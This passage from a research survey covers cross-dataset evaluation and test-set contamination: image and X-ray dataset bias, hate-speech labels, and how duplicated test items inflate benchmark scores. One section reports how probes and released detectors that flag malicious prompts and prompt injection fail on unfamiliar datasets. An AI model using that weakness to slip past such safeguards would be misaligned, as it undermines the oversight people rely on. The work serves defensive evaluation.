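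The most direct test would apply the same measure of similarity at both stages, but none of these researchers did this. Li and Wagle's results suggest that such a test should measure similarity in format and content separately. Their first collection, which has many customer requests, shared more vocabulary with JevBench than their 9,000-example mixture did, but it lowered the 4B model's JevBench score by 6.5 points, while the mixture left the score unchanged. About a third of JevBench's questions have only two options, as do 22% of the mixture's examples, but none of the first collection's questions do.

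## Tests that train on one dataset and score on another

Most of the experiments above moved a model between different tasks, so it was not very surprising when a source dataset failed to help. Failure is more informative when two datasets are meant to measure the same thing. If two collections of photographs both use the label "car", a model trained to recognise cars in one should recognise them in the other. To check this, researchers train a model on dataset A, then score it on unseen items from A and on items from dataset B. The fall in score from A to B is called the cross-dataset drop.

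### Reading a cross-dataset drop

Suppose a model trained on one set of hotel reviews correctly classifies 90% of new reviews from that set but only 75% of reviews from a second set. The second set may be harder. If a model trained on the second set's training split scores 78% there, then 12 points of the 15-point drop reflect the second set's difficulty and only 3 come from training on a different dataset. A cross-dataset test therefore needs a comparison model trained on the dataset used for scoring.

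The remaining 3 points can come from domain shift, label-definition mismatch or different label frequencies, because swapping one dataset for another usually changes all three. Researchers can rule out label frequency by giving every test set the same share of positive items, or by choosing a metric that doesn't depend on that share. A common one is *AUC*, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive item a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, and it needs no threshold. Separating domain shift from label-definition mismatch is harder, since the most direct way requires a second set of labels for the same items.

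### Photographs of cars and people

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained classifiers for "car" and "person" on each of six image datasets and tested every classifier on all six. The table shows the average precision of the car classifiers on four of the datasets.

| Trained on | LabelMe | PASCAL | ImageNet | Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 16.7 | 22.9 | 43.6 |
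| PASCAL | 25.5 | 35.2 | 43.9 | 44.2 |
| ImageNet | 29.6 | 36.0 | 57.4 | 52.3 |
| Caltech-101 | 31.1 | 19.5 | 33.1 | 96.9 |

Over all six datasets, the car classifiers averaged 53.4 on their own dataset and 27.5 on the others. But the scores in each row of the table depend on the difficulty of the test photographs as well as on transfer. The PASCAL classifier scored higher on ImageNet and Caltech-101 than on PASCAL, probably because the photographs in those two datasets are easier. Comparing scores within a column is fairer because the test photographs stay the same. On PASCAL, training on ImageNet worked as well as training on PASCAL. On Caltech-101, whose pictures tend to show a single object in the centre, classifiers trained on other datasets scored more than 44 points lower than the one trained on Caltech-101.

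Every test set contained 50 images with a car and 1,000 without, so label frequency cannot explain these differences. Much of the loss looks like domain shift. Caltech-101 has mostly side views of cars, ImageNet has many racing cars, and other objects often hide part of the cars in LabelMe. A dataset that contained only racing cars would also, in effect, define "car" as "racing car", and Torralba and Efros remark that no reasonable algorithm could learn from it that a family saloon is a car. Their experiment can't separate the effect of domain shift from the effect of differing label definitions.

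A related test, in which the model also had to locate the object, isolated one part of the domain shift. It kept each dataset's own cars but took the images without cars from all six datasets. The average score fell from 70.0 to 64.1, whereas testing on a different dataset had lowered it from 72.4 to 44.8. Some models had apparently learned to distinguish cars from the particular backgrounds in their own dataset, but this accounts for only a small part of the total loss.

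Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, compared six much larger collections, most of which have no shared labels. They trained networks without labels, to match two altered copies of the same image. On every collection, the network trained on that collection had the lowest loss. Label definitions and frequencies can't have contributed, so the whole gap is domain shift.

The gap was small between similar sources. On LAION, a network trained on DataComp had a loss of 1.80, compared with 1.78 for one trained on LAION itself. Both collections come from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A network trained on YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs, had a loss of 2.76 on LAION. Even collections of millions of images are therefore not interchangeable, although these losses don't measure how many objects each network would fail to recognise.

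### Dataset identity as a shortcut

Both pairs of researchers also trained classifiers to identify which dataset an image came from. Torralba and Efros used 12 datasets, with 1,000 training images from each. Their best classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. When they used only the cars cropped from images in five datasets, a classifier still identified the right dataset 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

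Liu and He trained a modern network on a million images from each of three collections, and it identified which collection an image came from 84.7% of the time, where guessing gives 33.3%. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4% on the same task, although they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked. The network still scored 68.4% after Liu and He shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels, so it wasn't relying only on traces of file compression. When they drew three "datasets" at random from a single collection, a network could learn which training images belonged to which, but it did no better than guessing on new ones. The network's success on real datasets therefore depended on differences that carry over to new images, not just on memorising the training images. Other researchers have since run the test on brain scans, driving scenes and text, according to *What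 Are We Really Measuring?* (2026).

A model that can recognise which dataset an example came from can use that to guess the label. Suppose a developer pools two sets of hotel reviews, one from a complaints page, where 90% are negative, and one from a page of guests' favourites, where 90% are positive. A model that learns only to tell the two pages apart, perhaps from their layout, can label 90% of the reviews correctly. If the developer splits the pooled reviews at random, both pages appear in the training and test sets, so the model scores 90% on the test even though it could only guess the labels of reviews from a third website.

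*Leave-one-dataset-out* testing removes this advantage. The developer trains the model on all the datasets but one, scores it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. The model isn't trained on the left-out dataset's labels, so recognising that dataset's style doesn't help. Factors other than the shortcut can also affect the difference between the random-split score and the leave-one-dataset-out score. The left-out dataset may contain kinds of item that the other datasets don't cover, or its makers may have labelled by a different rule.

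### Chest X-rays with several findings

Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, asked whether models fail on X-rays from other institutions because the images differ or because the labels do. They used more than 200,000 chest X-rays from four of the largest public datasets, all multi-label. They read the description of each label and identified 18 common labels. No dataset has all 18, so they ignored missing labels in training, as in the masked loss described earlier.

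They measured performance by AUC, which rules out label frequency in the test set as a direct cause of the differences in scores. Predictions of an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs (oedema) and fluid around them (effusion) transferred best between datasets, and predictions of "infiltration" transferred worst. For pneumonia, a model trained on the dataset from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) did poorly on the other datasets, while models trained on those datasets did poorly on the NIH one but well on the rest.

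Cohen and colleagues argue that a difference in images alone would not produce this pattern, because all the labels for a dataset belong to the same images. More than half of the labels transferred well, while the rest gave very mixed results. This is suggestive, but a difference in images could affect some labels more than others. For example, a change of X-ray machine could hide faint signs of pneumonia while leaving an enlarged heart easy to see.

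The relabelled images are stronger evidence. Other teams had given new labels to some of the NIH images, so the researchers could compare two sets of labels for identical images, without any domain shift. Agreement with the original positive labels was generally poor, and for pneumonia the F1 score was only 10%. F1 ignores the images that both sets mark as free of pneumonia, so this score means that the sets mostly disagreed about which images show it, though they could still have agreed on most images overall. Two of the relabelling projects agreed better with each other, with an F1 of 73% on the one label they shared.

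The people doing the relabelling also disagreed with each other. Three readers were not unanimous on 10% of images for "airspace opacity" and on 6% for "nodule or mass". Cohen and colleagues therefore doubt that better software for extracting labels from radiologists' reports would solve the problem.

Cohen and colleagues also trained a single network with 90 outputs, one for each pairing of a label with a dataset, and added a penalty that pushed the outputs for the same label to follow the same rule. For several labels, including "mass", "nodule" and "fibrosis", the rules remained different despite the penalty. The network predicted better when it had separate rules for nodules in different datasets. They suggest naming a model's predictions after its training data, as in "NIH pneumonia".

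Mismatched label definitions and labelling errors together must therefore explain a good part of the drop for pneumonia, though the study doesn't quantify their share. It has no relabelled images for most findings, so its results can't show how the drop divides among causes for the other labels.

### Hate speech and toxicity

Hate-speech detection has many datasets, and their makers disagree about what hate speech is. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, a review, cites work by Arango, Pérez and Poblete showing that existing models' published scores, measured on test splits of their own datasets, severely overestimated how well the models would perform on new cases. The review also cites similar findings by Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner and by several other teams. *xList-Hate* (2026) attributes the drop in performance on new data to differing definitions, uneven sampling of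 the kinds of hate speech, and models learning which words go with which label in one dataset.

In *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz used a single scheme to label tweets on five topics, including religion, gender and sport. They then trained models on some topics and tested them on others. Because the labelling rule stayed the same, the results give an idea of how much a change of topic alone affects scores. In English, these models reached on average 96% of the performance of a model trained on the target topic, and in Turkish 92%, a relative drop of 4% and 8%. Models trained on gender or religion transferred best to other topics, and those trained on sport transferred worst. Most pairs of datasets also differ in website, period and the way their makers searched for examples, so domain shift as a whole can lower scores further.

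Converting label formats can create a mismatch between datasets. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) reduces the labels of 16 datasets to "hate" and "neutral". Three of the datasets had separate labels for hateful and merely offensive posts, and both became "hate". A crude insult that targets no group may therefore count as hate in one of these three and as neutral in a dataset that originally had only two labels. The paper warns readers to keep this simplification in mind when comparing results across datasets.

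Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, kept the original labels instead. They pooled 36 English datasets, with about 650,000 training examples, and turned each label into the answer to a question. The question lists the dataset's categories, so one model can learn several definitions of hate speech and apply whichever the user asks for. As with separate output layers, the user must choose which dataset's categories suit a new post.

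A check for conflicting labels on posts that appeared in more than one dataset, made while removing duplicates, found only 75 conflicts after the labels were reduced to "hateful or offensive" and "neither". This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because most posts appear in only one dataset and the combined label hides disagreements about whether a post is hateful or only offensive.

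Their comparison with GPT-5 mini, prompted without fine-tuning, suggests that those finer distinctions matter. On HateXplain, which separates hateful, offensive and normal posts, a small model trained on that dataset alone scored 69.1 and GPT-5 mini scored 40.8. On the yes-or-no question in OffensEval 2020, the corresponding scores were 90.6 and 89.7. GPT-5 mini evidently recognises offensive language well. Its low score on HateXplain may mean that it distinguishes "hateful" from "offensive" differently from the annotators, although the two tests also differ in their posts and number of possible answers.

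Few cross-dataset results in this field can be broken down by cause. For example, *PersonaHate* (2026) trains detectors on synthetic posts and reports F1 scores above 70% on three of four benchmarks, each with a different labelling scheme. Because F1 varies with label frequency, readers can't tell from these scores whether the lower score on the fourth benchmark comes from different posts, a different definition or fewer positive examples.

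### Classifiers that flag malicious prompts

Companies put small classifiers in front of AI systems to flag prompts that ask for harmful content or try to subvert the system. Developers train many of these classifiers on public benchmarks. One type that needs little compute is a *probe*, which takes as input a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a prompt.

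Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven language models. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones came from either ForbiddenQuestions or BeaverTailsEval, a question set related to BeaverTails. The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven models.

| Harmful training prompts | New prompts from the training datasets | Dolly (all harmless) | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) |
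|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100 | 79.2–87.6 | 10.5–30.5 | 12.1–43.4 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4 | 89.0–95.2 | 0.0–7.5 | 0.4–15.2 |

Differences in how the datasets define their labels can explain little of this, since few annotators would call HarmBench's requests harmless. Label frequency can't change accuracy on a test set with only one label, although the balance of the training data may have made the probes too reluctant to flag anything. That reluctance can't be the whole explanation, because a probe on the largest Gemma model flagged 10.2% of Dolly's harmless prompts and none of HarmBench's harmful ones, which means it scored those harmless prompts above all the harmful ones.

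Wang and colleagues then had a language model rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same grammar and length. Probes trained on the original datasets classified only 8% to 37% of the rewritten prompts as harmless. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, that rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had learned the wording of the harmful datasets. This resembles the problem with images without cars, because the probes' harmless training examples all came from one dataset and none were written in the other dataset's style. A simple word-counting classifier did almost as well as the probes on new prompts from the training datasets, usually scoring above 95%.

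In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used more varied training data and still found a substantial gap. Fomin pooled 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts, then merged two of them for leave-one-dataset-out testing. The AUC of a probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 0.996 with random splits to 0.912 when each dataset was left out in turn. For three other models, the AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

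These datasets make it unusually easy to label prompts correctly without judging their content. Six of the 17 contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A program that recognised each prompt's dataset and always gave that dataset's more common label would be right about 90% of the time. The probe averaged 81.8% on datasets it had not seen. A simple classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 89.1% accuracy from the activations that the probe uses, and with 96.6% accuracy from another representation of the model's activity.

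The next table shows test accuracy on each dataset when Fomin included some of its data in training and when Fomin left the whole dataset out. The two columns use different samples from each dataset.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Dataset included in training | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8 | 77.8 |
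| Enron | 0% | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| Safeguard | 30% | 97.9 | 96.7 |

Enron consists of ordinary business emails, which are harmless by any sensible definition, so its loss of nearly 17 points must come from domain shift, including the loss of the shortcut. The shortcut is easiest in datasets with a single label, but the average gap across five mixed datasets was still 12.5 points. The makers of the mixed datasets may also have defined "malicious" differently, and the design can't separate this from a difference in the prompts.

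Fomin looked for the shortcut inside the model, with ambiguous results. Of the 50 features with the most influence on one classifier, 14 lost more than half their weight when a particular dataset was missing from training. But deleting those 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points because other features compensated, so Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap. Removing the 16 activation directions that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The information that identifies a dataset apparently overlaps with the information that identifies a malicious prompt.

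Testing on a dataset left out of training can still overstate how well a probe transfers if a similar dataset stays in training. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, both contain direct requests for harmful content. Fomin's probe caught 71.1% of their prompts when they were left out one at a time, but 44.6% when both were left out.

### Released detectors on unfamiliar benchmarks

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 released detectors on three benchmarks, two of which consist of data that AI agents receive from software tools. For each benchmark, Liu set every detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless items. The table gives the percentage of malicious items that each of four detectors caught.

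| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1 | 2.1 | 52.7 |
| Sheltron | 57.2 | 20.1 | 95.2 |
| Prismor | 4.0 | 72.2 | 15.2 |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7 | 82.2 | 100.0 |

A detector's rank on BIPIA was unrelated to its rank on AgentDojo. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.01. Between the two agent benchmarks it was only 0.28. The comparison fixes the false-alarm rate on each benchmark, so label frequency and badly placed thresholds can't explain these low correlations.

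PIGuard's training data explain its lead on BIPIA. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 BIPIA items, though Liu found none of the malicious text from BIPIA's test half among them. Its score is therefore legitimate for a familiar dataset but misleading as an estimate of performance on an unfamiliar one. Its training data also included, as short prompts, most of the malicious text that Liu inserted into τ-bench. This didn't help PIGuard, which caught 52.1% of the items with text it had seen and 55.8% of those with text it had not. Horizon-Labs led on both agent benchmarks, although Liu's audit found no text shared with its training data. Its developers had trained it on data laid out like the output of software tools.

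False alarms were more predictable. At default thresholds, the detectors' rankings by false-alarm rate on the two agent benchmarks had a τ of 0.67. A developer could therefore learn something useful from one agent benchmark about a detector's false alarms on another, but little about how many malicious items it would catch there.

Some apparent failures occur because the detector and the test dataset define positives differently. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector from the company ProtectAI had an F1 of 1.0 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data and 0.0 on JBB-Behaviors, a set of 200 unseen prompts, and treats this as evidence of memorisation. Fomin found that the same detector flagged 74% of prompts in one malicious category and all of those in another, but none of the direct requests for harmful content. ProtectAI built it to detect attempts to subvert an AI system, which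 direct requests for harmful content are not. JBB-Behaviors labels harmful requests as positive, so a detector could score zero on it without having memorised its training data.

### Remedies

Pooling datasets usually helped when the pool included the target's own training data. Liu and He trained a network on equal parts of all six image collections, without changing the total number of images. Its average loss was 1.87, compared with 1.91 for the best network trained on a single collection. Edman and colleagues compared their pooled hate-speech model with models trained on each target dataset separately. The pooled model scored higher on 14 of 17 tasks and averaged 70.3, compared with 68.0 for the separate models.

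Neither comparison measures how well a pooled model would do on a dataset outside the pool. In the X-ray study, a model trained on all the datasets beat nearly every model trained on one. Cohen and colleagues repeated the test without the target dataset in the pool and attributed the advantage to the target's own images, not to better generalisation. Fomin trained probes on 16 other datasets, and they still lost 8 points or more.

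Fomin also tried seven standard corrections, including reweighting the datasets and penalising the classifier for using information that identifies the source dataset. They changed accuracy on left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, had more success by adding a short instruction after each prompt, asking the language model to classify it, and reading the activations at that point. In leave-one-dataset-out tests across 13 benchmarks, this raised the AUC by up to about 4 points. Asking the model to sort prompts into "A" and "B", with no explanation of either, improved the AUC about as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign". The instruction helped most on datasets where the probe had been weakest.

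Labelled examples from the target dataset help much more than examples from other datasets. Torralba and Efros calculated that one LabelMe car was worth 0.26 PASCAL cars to a model tested on PASCAL. A developer with 1,250 PASCAL cars would need nearly 50,000 LabelMe cars to get the benefit of ten times as many PASCAL cars. The calculation assumes that adding source data keeps helping. Their curves showed no sign of levelling off, but if the two datasets defined "car" differently, the conflicting labels would set a minimum error that more LabelMe data could not reduce.

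In the table of prompt datasets, the gain from access to the target's training data ranges from about 1 point on Safeguard to 25 on Jayavibhav. Developers with less target data can fine-tune on what they have. Cohen and colleagues advise against fine-tuning on a hospital's own X-rays, because the model may learn only the local labelling habits, which would raise its score even if those habits were wrong. A model fine-tuned on the NIH data, for instance, would learn to reproduce pneumonia labels that later readers mostly did not confirm.

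Their objection is weaker when the local labels are reliable and the difference is in the images. A developer can check this by having experts relabel a few hundred target items without seeing the original labels. If the new labels match the originals, fine-tuning on the target mostly corrects for domain shift. If they don't, the developer has to decide which definition the model should follow before treating a higher score on the target as an improvement.

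## Experiments that put test questions into training data

Researchers measure how much test items in the training data inflate a score by training two copies of a model on otherwise identical data, with a known quantity of test items added for one copy.

Researchers can also use a clean copy to check the contamination formula's assumption that accuracy on held-out items stays fixed. If they put only half of a benchmark into the training data, they can see whether the score on the other half changes too.

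### Duplicates of half a benchmark

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on either exact duplicates of test items or semantic duplicates, which have the same solution but different wording.

The researchers made semantic duplicates of questions from three benchmarks. MuSR's 250 murder mysteries are long stories with two suspects, each generated from a tree of facts about motive, means and opportunity. A language model wrote a new story from the same tree, or from a tree with changes that don't affect the answer. ZebraLogic has 1,000 puzzles that are solved by filling in a grid from clues. The researchers reworded these, shuffled the clues or swapped one category for another, such as colours for shapes. MBPP consists of short Python tasks for beginners. A language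 model paraphrased these tasks and wrote alternative solutions.

Each run trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark's items (the seen half), then tested it on the original items from both halves. For MuSR and ZebraLogic, Olmo 3 also trained on worked reasoning from Claude Opus 4.5. Each benchmark had a control from a related field: TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval (also Python tasks) for MBPP. In the table below, "similar non-duplicates" are the non-duplicate items in Olmo 3's own training data whose embeddings were closest to those of the benchmark items.

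| Benchmark | Fine-tuned on | Seen half | Unseen half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Nothing | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates (three kinds) | 85.7 to 87.5 | 86.0 to 87.9 | 28.3 to 29.8 |
| | Similar non-duplicates | – | 65.3 to 68.6 | 25.1 to 26.7 |
| ZebraLogic | Nothing | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
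| | Reworded puzzles | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| | Reworded, shuffled and swapped | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| | Similar non-duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | Nothing | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | Similar non-duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by 20 to 22 points on both the seen and unseen halves, so memorising particular stories added almost nothing. For the unseen half, the training items were other mysteries from the same generator, so the gain there is what one would expect from training on the test task. Training on new mysteries with no counterpart in the benchmark would show whether the gain depends on duplicates.

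Some of the gain came from the worked reasoning. Olmo 3 scored 86% to 87% on MuSR after training on reasoning written by Opus, but 81% to 83% after equally long training on reasoning written by GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model. Opus itself scored 91.6%.

Spiesberger and colleagues use the term *shallow generalization* for gains that extend to held-out items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The MuSR results support the claim about held-out items much better than the claim about related benchmarks. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing would score about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. ARC-Challenge is a weak control for ZebraLogic because it contains science questions, not logic puzzles. The researchers acknowledge both problems.

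### Results that do not fit the pattern

On ZebraLogic, training on exact duplicates raised accuracy on both halves of the benchmark, but training on semantic duplicates barely helped on either. Combining all three changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that the combination made the puzzles and their worked solutions too different from the original test. Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of ZebraLogic before the experiment, so many of the "unseen" items were not new to it.

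Training on exact duplicates of half the MBPP questions raised scores on that half by 16.6 points and on the unseen half by only 2.4, which looks like memorisation. Training on semantic duplicates raised scores on the seen and unseen halves by similar amounts, 8.7 and 7.2 points. It also raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points, more than the score on MBPP, so it apparently improved the model's Python in general.

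In an earlier version of the paper, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), the researchers guess that the duplicates were varied enough to force the model to generalise. The instructions for generating the alternative solutions also required a comment above each line of code explaining what it does. Practice at writing these comments may have helped the model plan its programs.

The MBPP results are also the least certain. If we treat the scores as independent, the 7.2-point gain on the unseen half is about 1.5 standard errors, and the HumanEval gain is about 2.2. The evidence that MBPP duplicates help with HumanEval is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that they help with the rest of MBPP.

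### Duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data to find out how often such duplicates occur in practice. They compared embeddings to find the training items closest to each test item, then had a language model judge whether the closest matches were duplicates.

They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP task and for 76% of the problems in a test set from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, but none for MuSR. Filters that match words removed few of these duplicates. Olmo 3's procedure caught 5.8% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP ones. All the filters they tried, combined, caught 10.9% for Codeforces and 0.6% for MBPP.

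The researchers define duplicates broadly. One MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the numbers of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. They count a training item about the largest sum of any stretch of a list as its duplicate, because one textbook algorithm solves both. In 63% of the Codeforces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs that they classified, the two problems were different but could be solved with the same algorithm. Only 15% and 2%, respectively, were nearly word-for-word copies. By this standard, a good programming course would contaminate MBPP even if nobody copied anything from the benchmark.

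The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the stage that reinforces successful attempts at problems. The share was 70% or more for puzzles with grids of four by four or larger. Olmo 3's published ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies are probably the reason. However, the score had risen by over 10 points in the previous stage, where they found no duplicates, so other training could also explain some of the later rise. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

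### A 5% dose in three models

Spiesberger and colleagues then tried to reproduce a realistic rate of duplicates. From the search, they estimated that a typical MBPP task has about four semantic duplicates in every 10,000 training examples. To match this rate, they took 10,000 examples from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and replaced 500 of them (5%) with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. A second version contained 500 exact duplicates instead, and a third had no duplicates added.

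The experiment used the base versions of three models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The table shows their MuSR accuracy after fine-tuning for ten passes through the data.

| Model | Half of MuSR | Before | Clean data | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Seen | 49.9 | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| | Unseen | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
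| Qwen3 8B | Seen | 55.4 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| | Unseen | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Seen | 55.5 | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| | Unseen | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen half by 10 to 11 points over the clean run in all three models. Training on exact duplicates raised it by 11.7 points in Qwen3.5 and 6.6 in Qwen3, but by only 0.2 in Olmo 3. Both Qwen models also memorised nearly all the exact duplicates, so memorising some items doesn't stop a model from improving on others.

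After training on semantic duplicates, Qwen3.5 scores about 76% on the whole benchmark and 75% on the unseen half, compared with about 63% for the clean run. Removing the seen items would therefore leave most of the inflation undetected.

The Olmo 3 result is the weakest of the three. After five passes, the model's clean and contaminated versions did equally well on the unseen half. A gap appeared later, partly because the clean version's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The significance tests cover variation between questions but not between training runs, which can be large. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain gaps of similar size in the same direction in three models.

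It is harder to say whether real training data contains duplicates at this rate. If each of MBPP's 427 tasks had its own duplicates at the estimated rate, they would make up 17% of the training data, so either many examples count as duplicates of several tasks or the estimate is too high. The estimate also comes from simple programming tasks, whereas the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The experiment therefore shows how duplicates at this rate would affect MuSR scores, but not how much contamination has raised those scores in released models.

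### Copies in pretraining data

Test items can also appear in pretraining data, among billions of words of other text. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Models trained on 10 copies or fewer scored close to those trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies make up about 2% of the largest model's training data and a fifth of the smallest's.

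The models had memorised the solutions without learning the mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy was at most 0.04% at every dose. On MuSR, by contrast, training helped as much with new items as with old ones. Olmo 3 could already solve two-thirds of the mysteries, so it had some ability to build on. A model with 344 million parameters trained only on web text can hardly do competition mathematics, and it can raise its score only by reproducing memorised solutions.

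Random sampling can also disrupt recitation. A model that always picks the most probable next token can reproduce a memorised solution to the end, but if it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, one wrong choice can make it depart from the memorised text. At 1,000 copies, switching to ordinary random sampling cut the score by a factor of 40, to about the level of the clean models. The effect was larger for long solutions than for short ones.

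A single copy lowered the models' error in predicting the text of the reference solutions below the estimated minimum that clean training could reach with unlimited computing power. That minimum is extrapolated from five small models, which is a weak basis for such a strong claim. The single copy had little effect on the number of problems solved, so a developer who tracks prediction error could detect contamination well before it affects the benchmark score.

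The collapse on reworded problems suggests auditing a model for contamination by comparing its scores on original and paraphrased test items. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) tests this audit on models with known amounts of contamination, correcting for the difference found in a clean model. The corrected difference was 0.187 after training on test items and −0.012 after training on the official training split alone, so the audit did not flag legitimate training as contamination. But it was −0.091 after training on paraphrased test items, so the audit failed to detect that form of contamination.

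It takes much less exposure to test questions to raise scores on multiple-choice benchmarks than on MATH. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) divided the questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into groups. They kept one group out of the training data and inserted the questions in the other groups 4, 12, 32 or 144 times each. The table gives accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount a widely used rule recommends for getting the best model from a fixed computing budget.

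| Parameters | Held-out questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Putting four copies of a multiple-choice test in the training data added 11 points to the score of the model with 350 million parameters, while ten copies of MATH had almost no effect on a model of nearly the same size. A multiple-choice test only requires the model to give the right option a higher probability than the others, whereas MATH requires it to write out a whole solution.

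The same model answers the held-out and the inserted questions, so the table measures only the advantage of having seen a particular question. If the insertions also raised scores on the held-out questions, as they did on MuSR, the table would understate the total score inflation.

### Dilution and forgetting

The models in that table trained on fairly little text for their size. Bordt and colleagues found that the effect shrinks as training continues on fresh data. For the smallest model, 12 copies gave an 18-point advantage after twice the recommended amount of training. After 15 times the recommended amount, the advantage was too small to detect.

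To separate forgetting from dilution, the researchers inserted all the copies early in a training run and then continued with clean text. After a further five times the recommended amount of training text, the smallest model had no advantage left even on questions it had seen 144 times. The advantage disappeared completely only when the text was new. When the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens instead, part of it remained. The model retained questions best when their copies were spread evenly through training.

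The test was repeated on a larger model, OLMo-7B, by inserting four copies each of four benchmarks partway through its pretraining. Accuracy rose by an average of 17 percentage points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared.

The advantage from putting many copies of a test question in the training data doesn't always fade. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, seven times the recommended amount, with the copies spread throughout. Four copies gave an advantage of about 1 point, and 144 copies gave 19 points. *Hubble* (2025) provides models for such tests with 1 or 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. According to *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), after 500 billion tokens the 8-billion-parameter model still showed strong effects from moderate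 and high numbers of copies, while the smaller model showed large effects only from high numbers. That much training is 25 times the recommended amount for the smaller model but only about three times for the larger one.

*The Contamination Paradox* (Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains these differences by a model's capacity to memorise and its incentive to do so. Capacity is the number of parameters. The incentive is how much the model can reduce its training error by memorising the test items, relative to everything else it could learn, which depends on the test items' share of the data. Ten copies of the MATH test set make up 0.2% of a corpus of 7 billion tokens, but only about one part in a million of a corpus of 15 trillion, roughly what Llama 3 trained on. In the larger corpus, almost every adjustment to the model improves its predictions of other text.

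Current frontier models have far more capacity than the models in these experiments, which should make test items easier to memorize, but they also train on far more text, which dilutes each item. The experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they can't show which effect is larger at frontier scale. Test items' share of the training data also can't be the only measure of exposure, because Bordt and colleagues found that it matters when the copies appear during training.

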